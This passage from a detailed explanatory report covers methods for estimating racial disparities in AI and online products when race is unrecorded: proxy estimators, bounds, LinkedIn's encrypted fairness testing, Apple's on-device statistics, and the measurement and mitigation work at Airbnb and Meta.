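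Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, sets out when this works. The probabilities have to be calibrated among people with the same control variables, and the gap has to be the same for all of them. The probability also must not predict the outcome among people of the same true group. That last condition fails if Black users in mostly Black areas, who have high probabilities, get worse results than other Black users. Without control variables, the error is

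regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(q, Y | A)] / Var(q)

where Var(q) measures how much the probabilities vary between people. For the lender that considers only income, the regression gives an impossible gap of 250 percentage points. The approval rate rises by 100 points between neighbourhoods while the probability changes by only 0.4.

Kurbucz mainly studies what happens when an analyst replaces the probabilities with labels before running the regression. This usually distorts the result, and can distort some groups' coefficients much more than others'. An analyst needs only the probabilities and control variables, not anyone's true group, to calculate how the labels will combine the true effects.

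Labels also make the result look more certain than it is. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the interval based on the most likely label was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time. If ν is the bias divided by the standard error, the share of such intervals that contain the true value is approximately

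Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the bias is twice the standard error, the interval contains the true value 48% of the time. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, and the figure falls to 2%. A company with millions of users could therefore report a very precise interval around the wrong number.

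### Reporting a range

The true gap sometimes lies between the weighted and regression estimates. Suppose Black users fail more often than White users with the same proxies, and that within each true group, people with a higher probability of being Black also fail more often. Both covariances are then positive, so the weighted gap is too small and the regression gap is too large. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses such conditions to train fairer models when only a small part of the data has true labels. It uses the labelled part to enforce the conditions, so that the estimated gap limits how large the true gap can be.

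A range can be enough to show that a disparity exists. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) put bounds on the racial difference in audit rates. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, which is a large disparity even at the low end.

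In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) ask what an analyst can conclude without assuming anything about how group and outcome are related. Among people with the same proxies, the analyst knows the share q who belong to the group and the share m whom the product failed, but not the share in both categories. The share in both is at least the larger of 0 and q + m − 1, and at most the smaller of q and m.

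In the surname example, 800 of the 1,000 people with the first surname are Black, and the product failed 90 of the 1,000. Those 90 people could all be Black or all be White. The same is true of the 55 people with the second surname whom the product failed. At one extreme, the product failed 145 of 900 Black users and no White users, a gap of 16.1 points. At the other, it failed 145 of 1,100 White users and no Black users, a gap of −13.2 points. The data are consistent with any gap between these values.

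Bounds this wide are likely whenever failures are rare and the proxies are imperfect, as is the case for many AI products. Kallus and colleagues also found wide ranges when they used county, income or both as proxies in 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but every range also included zero. In their second case study, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

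Kallus and colleagues regard any single estimate of the gap as spurious unless strong assumptions hold, and they are right that the data alone cannot establish one. But a company that relied only on these bounds would rarely detect a gap, so in practice it needs to decide which assumptions it can defend.

### Comparing surnames within an area

McCartan, Imai and their colleagues propose Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname has no further connection with the outcome. For party registration, this would mean that White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in one area are equally likely to be Democrats. That is easier to believe than weighting's assumption that among people with the same surname in the same area, race has no further connection with the outcome. White and Black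 voters named Smith in one area would then be equally likely to be Democrats, which is implausible.

Under this assumption, each surname provides an equation. In the surname example, with b as the error rate for Black users and w as the rate for White users,

0.8b + 0.2w = 9%

0.1b + 0.9w = 5.5%

The solution is b = 10% and w = 5%. Because both surnames come from the same area, a difference between rich and poor areas can't distort the result.

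Real data have thousands of surnames, and chance variation keeps the equations from agreeing exactly. Solving them by ordinary regression can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between those limits. Its recommended version also uses data from other areas when estimating rates for areas with few people. It then averages the areas' results for each group, weighting each area by the share of the group that lives there. On the million North Carolina voters, this took less than 23 seconds on a laptop.

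| Method | Estimated Black–White gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Reported race (the true gap) | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 24.1 points |
| Threshold estimator | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, each area separately | 47.9 points |
| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 points |

BIRDiE still missed about six points, but that is much better than 22 or 30. More precise addresses made little difference for any method. McCartan, Imai and their colleagues conclude that calibration matters far more than accuracy about individuals, which also reduces the incentive to gather more personal data. BIRDiE's advantage was clearest for Black and White voters, who made up most of the sample. For Hispanic and Asian voters, all the methods did about equally well.

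BIRDiE's assumption fails if names themselves affect the outcome, as when a recruiter rejects applicants because of their names. It can also fail when a racial category is too broad. For example, if a speech recogniser makes fewer errors with Indian accents than with Vietnamese ones, surnames will predict its errors among Asian users. Using first names is riskier than using surnames, because parents' choice of first name is more closely related to social class.

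Analysts can partly check for these problems by sorting surnames by national origin and adding the categories to the model. If the results change a lot, the assumption is doubtful. When the researchers did this with nine categories, the estimated party registration rates changed by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.6 points.

Using addresses to estimate race can also distort the measured gap when location affects the outcome directly. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers lending, where location may affect approval in this way. An analyst can model each area's effect, as BIRDiE does, or estimate race from surnames alone, which avoids the problem but makes the estimate less precise.

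Some measures need more than one outcome. A plagiarism detector's false positive rate, for example, is the share of students it flags among those who did not copy. An analyst can't just drop the students who copied and keep the original group probabilities, because the share who copied may differ between groups. One solution is to combine flagging and copying into a single outcome with four possible values. If 8% of a group are innocent and flagged, and 72% are innocent and not flagged, the false positive rate is 8/80, or 10%. The researchers tested this approach by estimating party registration separately for people who had and had not voted in 2020. BIRDiE's overall error was about a quarter of the weighted estimator's and a third of the threshold estimator's.

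### Checking with people whose group is known

An analyst using any of these methods still needs some true labels to fully test whether the probabilities are calibrated and whether surnames affect the outcome within a racial group. McCartan, Imai and their colleagues recommend a small survey, and say that even millions of records can't replace a good random sample of people whose race is known.

A small sample by itself gives only a rough estimate of the gap. With 500 Black and 500 White users and true error rates of 10% and 5%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.3 points either side of the estimate. A better use of the sample is to correct the weighted estimate for all users. Suppose the gap in the sample is 5.4 points with true labels but 2.8 points with the weighted estimator, which is therefore 2.6 points too low. If the weighted estimator gives 2.5 points for all users,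 the corrected estimate is 5.1 points. Chance affects this correction less than it affects the sample's own gap, and better proxies make the correction more precise.

But the sample has to be close to random. If people the product failed are less likely to answer, as in the earlier identity check example, the correction will extend that bias to the estimate for all users. Paying a few hundred randomly chosen users to take part, and following up with those who don't reply, is probably more useful than collecting thousands of answers from a banner in an app.

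### Choosing an estimator

An analyst who has group probabilities and a record of outcomes could proceed as follows.

1. List the ways in which group membership could affect the outcome. It might act through the name, through the address, or through something the proxies don't capture, such as an accent or skin tone.
2. Check calibration on people whose group is known and who resemble the product's users. If the racial make-up of the user base is known, use it in place of the national one when calculating the probabilities. Both weighting and BIRDiE need calibrated probabilities, as Chasalow and colleagues note.
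3. Use the weighted estimator if the outcome depends only on information that went into the probabilities. This can be true of an automated decision, such as a loan approval, if the analyst includes all of the model's inputs when estimating race. It is rarely true of error rates, which also depend on what the right answer was.
4. Use BIRDiE if group membership may affect the outcome in other ways but surnames probably don't, as with a speech recogniser or a face-recognition check. Then add surname origins to the model and see whether the answer changes.
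5. If both names and other characteristics of the group could matter, as when a recruiter reads a CV and then interviews the applicant, report a range. The weighted and regression estimates can serve as its ends if there is good reason to believe that both covariances have the same sign as the gap. Otherwise, use the wider bounds of Kallus and colleagues.
6. Use the threshold estimator only if the classifier returns labels without usable probabilities, as many language models do. In that case, use people with known labels to measure the mixing, and check whether the product fails mislabelled people as often as others in their group.
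7. Survey a random sample if the law and the budget allow it, and correct the estimate with the results.
8. Choose the estimator and any cut-off before calculating the gap. In the mortgage data, changing the cut-off alone changed the estimated gap, so an analyst who tried several could pick the most convenient answer.

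## Computing the result without exposing anyone's label

To compute a gap, a tester has to combine each user's group probabilities with a record of how the product treated that user. A table that lists both beside people's names is dangerous in at least four ways. A curious employee could look up a colleague. A hacker could steal the table. An analyst allowed to see only totals could run the same calculation twice, with and without one person. If the expected number of Black users falls from 412.00 to 411.29, that person's estimated probability of being Black is 71%. The company could also use the table for other purposes, such as choosing who sees an advertisement.

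Two techniques can reduce these risks. Secure computation is cryptography that lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness so that an output reveals little about any one person. LinkedIn now tests its products with a system that combines the two. Osoba and colleagues described this system in June 2026.

### Designs that LinkedIn rejected

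About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race, and they are not a random sample. LinkedIn first tried to correct for this statistically, using estimates of how likely different members were to answer. The corrected gaps were in the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

Another idea was to infer race from the affiliations members express on the site. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the system in 2024, rejected this because affiliations are unreliable evidence and LinkedIn did not want to assign anyone a race. The remaining option was to use BISG probabilities, supplemented by the survey answers, but LinkedIn still had to decide where to keep them.

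The first design put all the data in one isolated place and ran the tests there. LinkedIn dropped it because it meant storing sensitive data and computing on it directly. The second design randomly changed some survey answers, stored the answers encrypted and decrypted them for each test. Analysts would still have worked on readable data, and LinkedIn would have kept a permanent table in which some members had a deliberately false race. Because of speed and scale, Badrinarayanan and colleagues did not consider encrypting the whole dataset with a method that allows any calculation on encrypted data.

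In the final design, LinkedIn creates the probabilities afresh for each test, encrypts them immediately and deletes them afterwards.

### Two teams and an encrypted join

Two teams at LinkedIn split the work. The testing team, which handles privacy and responsible AI, holds the group probabilities. The product team holds the outcomes, meaning the AI system's scores and what happened to each user. The teams have to match their records without showing each other their lists of members.

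The two teams match their records using commutative encryption, which gives the same result whichever team encrypts first. In a toy version, both teams convert a member's ID to the same number, say 5, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The testing team's secret key is 3 and the product team's is 7. The testing team calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The product team then calculates 10⁷, which leaves 14. In the opposite order, 5⁷ leaves 17, and 17³ also leaves 14. The teams can therefore recognise the same member by the number 14, which neither could have calculated alone. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the keys.

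A test then goes as follows.

1. The testing team makes a table of member IDs, each with six group probabilities. It encrypts the IDs with its commutative key and the probabilities with another key, sends everything to the product team and deletes the readable table.
2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. The shuffling stops the testing team from recognising members by their position in the table.
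3. The product team encrypts its own users' IDs and outcomes and sends them to the testing team.
4. The testing team encrypts those IDs a second time, matches the two tables and deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate weighted sums of the outcomes, which are still encrypted.
6. The product team decrypts the sums and calculates each group's result.

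Step 5 relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone without the key add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known numbers. Suppose three users have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being Black, and the product failed the first two. The testing team receives the outcomes 1, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The encryption only handles whole numbers, so the team multiplies the probabilities by 10. It then computes 7×1 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 9 without seeing the 9. The total weight is 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the weighted failure rate is 9/10.

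The encryption doesn't allow division, so the product team has to decrypt both totals and divide them. To hide the totals, the testing team first multiplies both by the same random number. If the totals are 9 and 10 and the random number is 37, the product team sees 333 and 370, whose ratio is still 0.9. The product team can sometimes recover the original totals, although Osoba and colleagues write that this method reveals neither. In this example, the largest number that divides both 333 and 370 is 37, and dividing by it gives 9 and 10. This works exactly when the original totals have no common factor greater than 1. The totals reveal only the estimated size of each group in the dataset, but an analyst could use them for the subtraction described at the start of this section.

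Each team generates its own keys, keeps them only in working memory and destroys them after the test, so a thief who later copied the stored files could not read them. In 2024 the system could match one million records with another million in about eight minutes, and 20 million with 20 million in under an hour. Testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable program run by one party, because many bugs appeared only when the two sides interacted.

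The encryption also limits the choice of estimator. The weighted estimator works here because it needs only sums. BIRDiE was much more accurate in the voter test, but it repeatedly fits a statistical model to names, places and outcomes, so it would need a more complicated and probably slower protocol.

### Adding noise to the survey answers

Encryption doesn't protect people from what the results themselves reveal. LinkedIn therefore alters some survey answers before combining them with the BISG estimates, using a technique from the 1960s called randomised response. With k possible answers, the system keeps a person's true answer with probability

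e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other answers at random. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) controls the amount of noise, with smaller values giving more privacy. LinkedIn uses six categories and an ε of 4.5. Since e^4.5 is about 90, the system keeps 90/95 of the answers, or 94.7%, and switches to each of the other five categories with a probability of 1/95, or about 1.1%.

Differential privacy guarantees that any output is at most e^ε times as likely for one true answer as for another. Here, someone who answered "Black" is 90 times as likely to have "Black" in the altered data as someone who gave any other answer. An observer who sees "Black" in the altered data can therefore multiply the odds that the person answered "Black" by 90. If the observer thought there was a 1% chance of this beforehand, the odds go from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of 48%. If the observer began with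 even odds, the probability rises to 99%. The noise therefore lets people credibly deny their true answer only when an observer would already have thought that answer unlikely.

The table compares this setting with others. The last column assumes that 10,000 people answer, 1% of them belong to a small group, and the analyst corrects for the noise when estimating the group's share.

| ε | Most that the odds can change | True answers kept | 95% margin of error for the small group's share |
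|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 35.2% | ±3.0 points |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 59.6% | ±1.1 points |
| 4.5 | 90 times | 94.7% | ±0.3 points |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.98% | ±0.2 points |

With an ε of 1, the analyst could not tell whether the small group was present. This is a good reason for LinkedIn to choose a higher ε, but a company that does so can't call its data strongly protected just because it uses differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in 2025 to help organisations judge such claims, and gives the example of a software vendor that promises re-identification will be impossible.

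Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high for a guarantee used alone, and say that LinkedIn also relies on its other protections. One of these, clipping, makes a survey answer look like a confident estimate. Without it, a survey answer would stand out in the table as a probability of 1 beside five zeros. The system randomly lowers any probability above 0.825 and spreads the difference over the other groups. For 90% of members, the highest BISG probability is below 0.825.

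Repeated tests can weaken the protection that noise provides. LinkedIn doesn't store the altered answers, so it presumably draws new noise for each test. Someone who saw the same person's altered answer twice, and found "Black" both times, could multiply the odds that the original answer was "Black" by 90 × 90, or 8,100. LinkedIn relies mostly on administrative rules to prevent this. Each new measurement needs approval, the dataset must contain a minimum number of records, and product teams may not repeat a test with only a few entries changed.

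The noise also distorts the measured gap. If 1% of respondents belong to a group, about 2% will have its label in the altered data, and more than half of those labels will be false. An analyst can correct for this because the error rates are known. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed the correction as future work, and Osoba and colleagues do not include it in the steps they describe. The distortion is probably small for large groups, since the survey covers only 6% of members. It may be larger for Native American members, because BISG rarely identifies them with confidence and survey answers could therefore make up much of the group's total weight.

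### What LinkedIn's tests found

LinkedIn checked its BISG estimates against the survey answers using cross-entropy, which penalises estimates that give a low probability to the answer a person gave. Adding first names made no meaningful difference. Dropping the ZIP code slightly improved the overall score but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the standard combination of surname and ZIP code. It still uses name tables from the 2010 census rather than the 2020 census.

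This check is weak evidence that the probabilities are calibrated for LinkedIn's members. A method can score well overall and still be badly calibrated for one group. Survey respondents also held senior roles far more often than US members in general, though the gap between White and Black members was similar. Among respondents, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, whereas LinkedIn's system estimated 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members.

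LinkedIn then tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data. Osoba and colleagues created 40,000 ranked lists with known differences between neighbouring positions and ran them through the whole system. Every result was within 0.0003 of the true difference. For example, the system returned 0.1202 where the true difference was 0.1200. This is convincing evidence that the encryption doesn't distort the results. The test doesn't show whether the estimated labels are good enough, because the researchers generated the group probabilities at random, independently of the outcomes.

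Osoba and colleagues report two measurements of real products, the first of a system that ranks members. To have enough data, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. They looked at neighbouring members in the top six positions and checked whether the lower-ranked one turned out to be more relevant on average, which would suggest that the system had ranked the other too high. They found no statistically significant sign of this in either direction.

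The test could miss a moderate bias, though. Suppose neighbours in a fair ranking differ in relevance by 0.05 on average. If a system favoured the comparison group, the average difference might fall to 0.01 when a member of that group ranked higher, and rise to 0.09 when a member of the combined group did. Both differences are positive, so the system would pass. Combining three groups could also hide a problem that affected only one of them.

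The second measurement was of a system that recommends items to members. The researchers measured ranking quality with NDCG, a score that is higher when the most relevant items are near the top. They calculated it for all six racial groups and found that the 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so they classified the system as having low bias.

### How a gap could have gone unnoticed

Two groups can have different error rates even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the error rate is 10.0% for one group and 12.0% for another, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.2 points. The intervals overlap, since they run from 8.8% to 11.2% and from 10.8% to 13.2%. But if the estimates are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore 0.3 to 3.7 points, which excludes zero. If the true difference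 were 2.0 points, a tester would detect it 64% of the time by checking the difference directly, but only 32% of the time by checking whether the two intervals were separate.

A strict rule has some merit with six groups, because they form 15 pairs and some pairs would differ by chance. But LinkedIn could test the differences directly with little extra work. To calculate its intervals, the system draws about 1,000 random samples from the data, with some records repeated and others left out, and computes each group's result in every sample. The product team already decrypts all these results, so it could subtract one group's result from another's within each sample and see how much the difference varies. This would also account for the estimates not being independent, since every member counts partly towards several groups.

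The intervals also leave out errors in the group probabilities. They show how much the result would vary with a different sample of members, but each sample uses the same estimated probabilities, so any bias remains. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and note that members with vague probabilities pull measured gaps towards zero. At the extreme, if every member were 50% likely to be Black and 50% likely to be White, the weighted results for the two groups would be identical however badly the product treated one of them.

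LinkedIn could partly address this with its existing cryptography. The regression estimator also needs only sums of outcomes multiplied by known numbers, so the testing team could calculate those sums without decrypting the outcomes. Reporting both would at least show whether the result depends on the estimator, and under the conditions described earlier, the two estimates would give a range for the true gap.

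The tests also left out many of the products' users. LinkedIn excluded everyone outside the United States and, because of local privacy laws, residents of some US states, which Osoba and colleagues do not name. In the recommendation test, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test dataset, and the researchers think the exclusions are the most likely cause. If they are right, the recommendations were noticeably worse for members included in the fairness test than for those excluded, and the test's results may not apply to the excluded members.

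Osoba and colleagues don't publish each group's scores or the width of the intervals, so a reader can't work out how large a gap the tests would have missed. Their results are consistent with fair products, but also with gaps that the method wasn't sensitive enough to detect.

### Keeping labels on users' devices

Another approach is to leave each person's group label on that person's phone. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examines differentially private federated statistics, a technique in which a company sends a question to many devices. Each device calculates an answer from its own data, adds noise to the answer and sends it back. The company sees only the combined results.

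One example is Apple's IDs in Wallet, which lets people in some US states keep a driving licence on their phones. To add a licence, users take a photograph of themselves, and the state decides whether to approve the request. According to Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, users can help Apple check this process for bias by sharing their age, sex, apparent skin tone and, if available, race or ethnicity, along with the state's decision. Apple adds noise to the data before they leave the phone, collects the data for 90 days and lets users withdraw at any time.

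When noise is added on the phone, a company never has to receive the true answer. LinkedIn, by contrast, collects the true survey answers first, and its testing team needs them in order to add the noise. Its method still counts as "local" differential privacy because it alters each person's answer separately before any totals exist. LinkedIn also includes members in its tests unless they opt out, while Apple asks people to opt in.

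As with a survey, the people who opt in may be unrepresentative, and the noise makes small groups even harder to measure. Villeneuve and colleagues describe an ε of 0 or 1 as highly private, 2 to 10 as offering some privacy, and anything above 10 as offering little or none. They recommend choosing the value with the people most at risk of harm in mind, but a small religious minority, for example, might need strong noise to avoid exposure and weak noise for a test to detect that the product works poorly for them.

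How long to keep the data is a similar choice. Villeneuve and colleagues imagine a sect with 20 members among 500 users. If the company deletes data after 30 days, all 20 might have to agree to share their data in the same month for the company to analyse the group accurately. If it keeps data for two years, it can send each phone many more queries, and could adapt them until they single out one device. They suggest limiting the total privacy loss from all the queries in a month, because a limit on each query doesn't stop the losses from adding up.

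They also argue that protecting privacy doesn't settle whether the categories are right, whether people understood what they agreed to, or whether anyone will fix a bias the test finds. Their paper draws on discussions with 38 experts and on details Apple supplied, and it does not evaluate how well Apple's test worked. Apple is a founding partner of the Partnership on AI and donates to it, and an Apple employee sat on its board when the paper came out. Neither the paper nor Apple's descriptions give approval rates by group.

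LinkedIn's main problem was that most members never stated their race, and on-device statistics would not have solved it. In principle, a phone could use its owner's name and address to calculate BISG probabilities and then add noise to those probabilities, but the owner would still have to trust the company that wrote the software.

### When one company runs both teams

LinkedIn's system protects best against a curious employee who works alone. No one on either team sees a member's ID, group probabilities and outcomes together in readable form. The system protects less well against a determined employee. A surname and ZIP code often produce a distinctive set of six probabilities, so someone on the testing team who recalculated the estimates for all members could probably recognise some of the rows in step 5. They would then learn who was in the product team's data, but not those members'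 outcomes. Badrinarayanan and colleagues hoped to keep the probabilities encrypted during this step, but in the 2026 version the testing team still decrypts them.

A dishonest product team could work out one member's group probabilities. Because it supplies the outcomes, it could enter 1 for that member and 0 for everybody else. Each group's result would then be the member's probability of belonging to that group divided by the group's total weight, and with the totals the team could calculate the probability. The testing team would not notice, because it can't read the outcomes, and requiring a minimum number of records would not prevent this. LinkedIn would have to catch the trick when approving the measurement or by inspecting the product team's code.

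A breach is less dangerous than it would be if LinkedIn kept a permanent table of estimated race, because a thief would find only encrypted files whose keys no longer exist. But LinkedIn still has its members' names, locations and survey answers, and a thief who obtained the names and ZIP codes could calculate the same BISG probabilities from public census tables.

The system offers least protection against LinkedIn itself. Its managers could order the two teams to share their keys, keep the readable table or run the calculation for another purpose. Both teams' programs run on the same computer cluster. Access rules keep each team out of the other's files, but LinkedIn controls those rules and the approval of new measurements. Osoba and colleagues wanted a design that didn't require trusting either team, and they largely achieved this for teams that follow the protocol. But members still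 have to trust LinkedIn, which employs both teams, and they can't check for themselves that it deleted anything. Unlike LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta brought outside organisations into their calculations.

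## How Airbnb and Meta measured, acted and were checked

Airbnb and Meta both tried to close the gaps they measured. Airbnb had an outside partner judge its guests' race, found that Black guests succeeded less often in booking, and changed features for everyone. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to build a system that estimates the racial mix of the people seeing a housing ad and adjusts that mix while the ad runs. A reviewer paid by Meta checked its figures, and academics tested the system by buying ads themselves.

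### Airbnb's labels

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 with the racial justice organisation Color Of Change, to find out whether guests' experiences in the United States differ by perceived race. An outside partner looks at a guest's first name and profile photograph and records the race that other people would probably perceive. Airbnb anonymises the booking records first, so nobody can easily trace a label back to an account.

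The anonymisation builds on k-anonymity, a rule that every record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 5 and only one guest made exactly 37 booking requests. Airbnb would have to replace that number with a less precise one, perhaps "more than 20", so that at least five guests had the same entry. But if all of them had the same perceived race, anyone who knew that a certain guest was in the group would learn that guest's perceived race. Airbnb therefore also requires each group to include more than one perceived race.

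Airbnb then calculates the booking success rate, which is the share of requests that end in a confirmed reservation after the guest clicks "Reserve". In a random sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, the rate was 91.4% for guests perceived as Black and 94.1% for guests perceived as White. This gap of 2.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error would be about 0.3 points even if guests perceived as Black had made only 5% of the requests.

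The gap may be much larger where hosts make the decision. Most reservations use Instant Book, which doesn't need the host's approval. If 60% of each group's requests went through Instant Book and all succeeded, the whole 2.7-point gap would come from the other 40%. The gap among those requests would be 2.7/0.4, or about 6.8 points.

The labels also don't quite match what hosts see. Since about 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photograph only after accepting the reservation, while the outside partner labels guests using both the photograph and the name. If a Black guest has a name that most people associate with White Americans, the partner will probably record "Black", but the host may have assumed the guest was White. Including such guests would make discrimination based on names look weaker than it is.

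### What Airbnb changed

Airbnb estimates that hiding the photographs closed less than half a percentage point of the gap between Black and White guests, or about a fifth of it at the time. It found no statistically significant effect for other groups. After the 2021 measurements it made further changes, which Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) describes:

- It made Instant Book available to more people. Some hosts had limited it to guests whom every previous host had recommended, and Airbnb adopted a broader definition of a good record. It had earlier estimated that changes made in November 2022 would let at least 5 million more people use the feature.
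- It displayed pending requests more prominently to hosts, so that fewer went unanswered.
- It made it easier to add travel companions to a reservation, so that they could receive reviews too. Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews than White and Asian guests, and guests with reviews are more likely to get a booking.
- It asked hosts who declined a request for more specific reasons, and introduced stricter penalties for some cancellations.

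All of these features work without data on a guest's race. Airbnb used the labels to find the problem and then changed the product for all guests, which is probably easier to defend in court than treating people differently by race.

By 2023 the booking success rate was 94.8% for Black guests and 96.2% for White guests. The gap had fallen to 1.4 points, and every group's rate had risen.

Airbnb attributes the improvement to "a number of factors", including its own changes. It had no comparison group of guests who kept the old features. Travel in 2021 was still recovering from the pandemic, so demand and the mix of guests may also have changed.

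A general rise in success would narrow the gap even if nothing helped Black guests in particular. White guests' failure rate fell from 5.9% to 3.8%. If Black guests' rate had fallen by the same proportion, from 8.6% to 5.5%, the gap would have been 1.7 points. The general improvement could therefore account for about 1.0 of the 1.3 points by which the gap narrowed. Airbnb may well have caused much of that improvement, for example by getting hosts to answer more requests. But Black guests' requests were still 37% more likely to fail than White guests' in 2023, compared with 46% in 2021.

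Civil rights and privacy organisations advised Airbnb throughout. Laura Murphy, who led a civil rights audit of the company in 2016 and still works with it, praises its progress in her introduction to the 2024 update. These relationships make it harder for Airbnb to abandon the project quietly. However, the update doesn't mention anyone outside the company recalculating the rates, or state how often the labels are wrong.

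Airbnb's first publication of the 2021 results contains a likely error that readers can find without access to the data. It lists a success rate of 94.4% for Latino guests, which would put them 3.0 points ahead of Black guests, yet the same page describes the 2.7-point gap between Black and White guests as the widest. The later update gives 93.4% for Latino guests, so the first figure was probably a typo.

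### Meta's plan for estimating race

In November 2021 Meta published a plan for measuring whether its products work differently for people of different races. The plan relied on a survey and on BISG. Bogen, who later wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology's guide, co-wrote it.

Meta invited Instagram users to state their race, then split each answer into encrypted parts and gave them to different outside institutions, so that no institution could read an answer alone. This gives users some protection against Meta itself, because it can't simply order the institutions to combine the parts.

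Meta uses a 50% cut-off for BISG. It adds noise to the resulting totals and doesn't store anyone's stated or estimated race in its user database, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance with the housing settlement.

### Changing who sees a housing advertisement

The housing case began in 2018 with a complaint that Meta's advertising system broke the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. An advertiser can choose a neutral audience and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software predicts who will respond and shows the ad to those people.

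Meta settled in June 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) also required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing advertisements.

The VRS compares an advertisement's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who see the advertisement. Meta weights each eligible person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days. For example, if ten eligible men saw 300 advertisements each and ten eligible women saw 100 each, the eligible audience counts as 75% male,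 and that becomes the target for the actual audience.

For each advertisement, the variance is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum covers all groups and the delivered share is a group's share of the times Meta showed the advertisement, known as impressions. Suppose the eligible shares are 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the delivered shares are 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from Black to White users to match the eligible audience.

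The VRS changes the mix by adjusting bids. Whenever Meta can show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction and scores each candidate as

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

In an invented example, an advertisement for a flat has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the advertisement wins. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that already sees the advertisement too often.

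The software that makes these adjustments doesn't receive anyone's race or sex. It gets a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest noisy measurement of the variance. From these, it predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the variance. The summary must still contain information related to race and sex, or the software couldn't shift the audience.

Mislabelling can make the variance look smaller than it is. Suppose everyone is Black or White, half the eligible audience is Black, and Black users get 65% of the impressions. The true variance is 15%. With the error rates from North Carolina, where BIFSG labelled 64.7% of Black voters and 6.6% of White voters as Black, the measured Black share would be 35.7% of the eligible audience and 44.4% of the impressions. The measured variance would be 8.7%, so an advertisement well outside a 10% limit would appear to meet it.

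### What Guidehouse checked

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for how many housing advertisements must have a variance of no more than 10%, and how many must have a variance of no more than 5%. Guidehouse reviewed the results every four months. The table gives its figures for May to August 2024.

| Measure | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
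|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one in seven of the larger advertisements still had a racial variance above 10%. The targets did not limit how far above 10% the variance could be.

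Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but it does little to show whether the totals were right.

Guidehouse therefore also created artificial users and advertisements and had Meta run them through its process. Meta measures a sample of about 6,000 people from the eligible audience. Its samples of the artificial users had the same mix of sex and estimated race as a random sample would. The results were sensitive to the BISG cut-off, but Guidehouse accepted 50% because researchers and regulators often use it. Common use doesn't establish that the labels were accurate enough for Meta's users.

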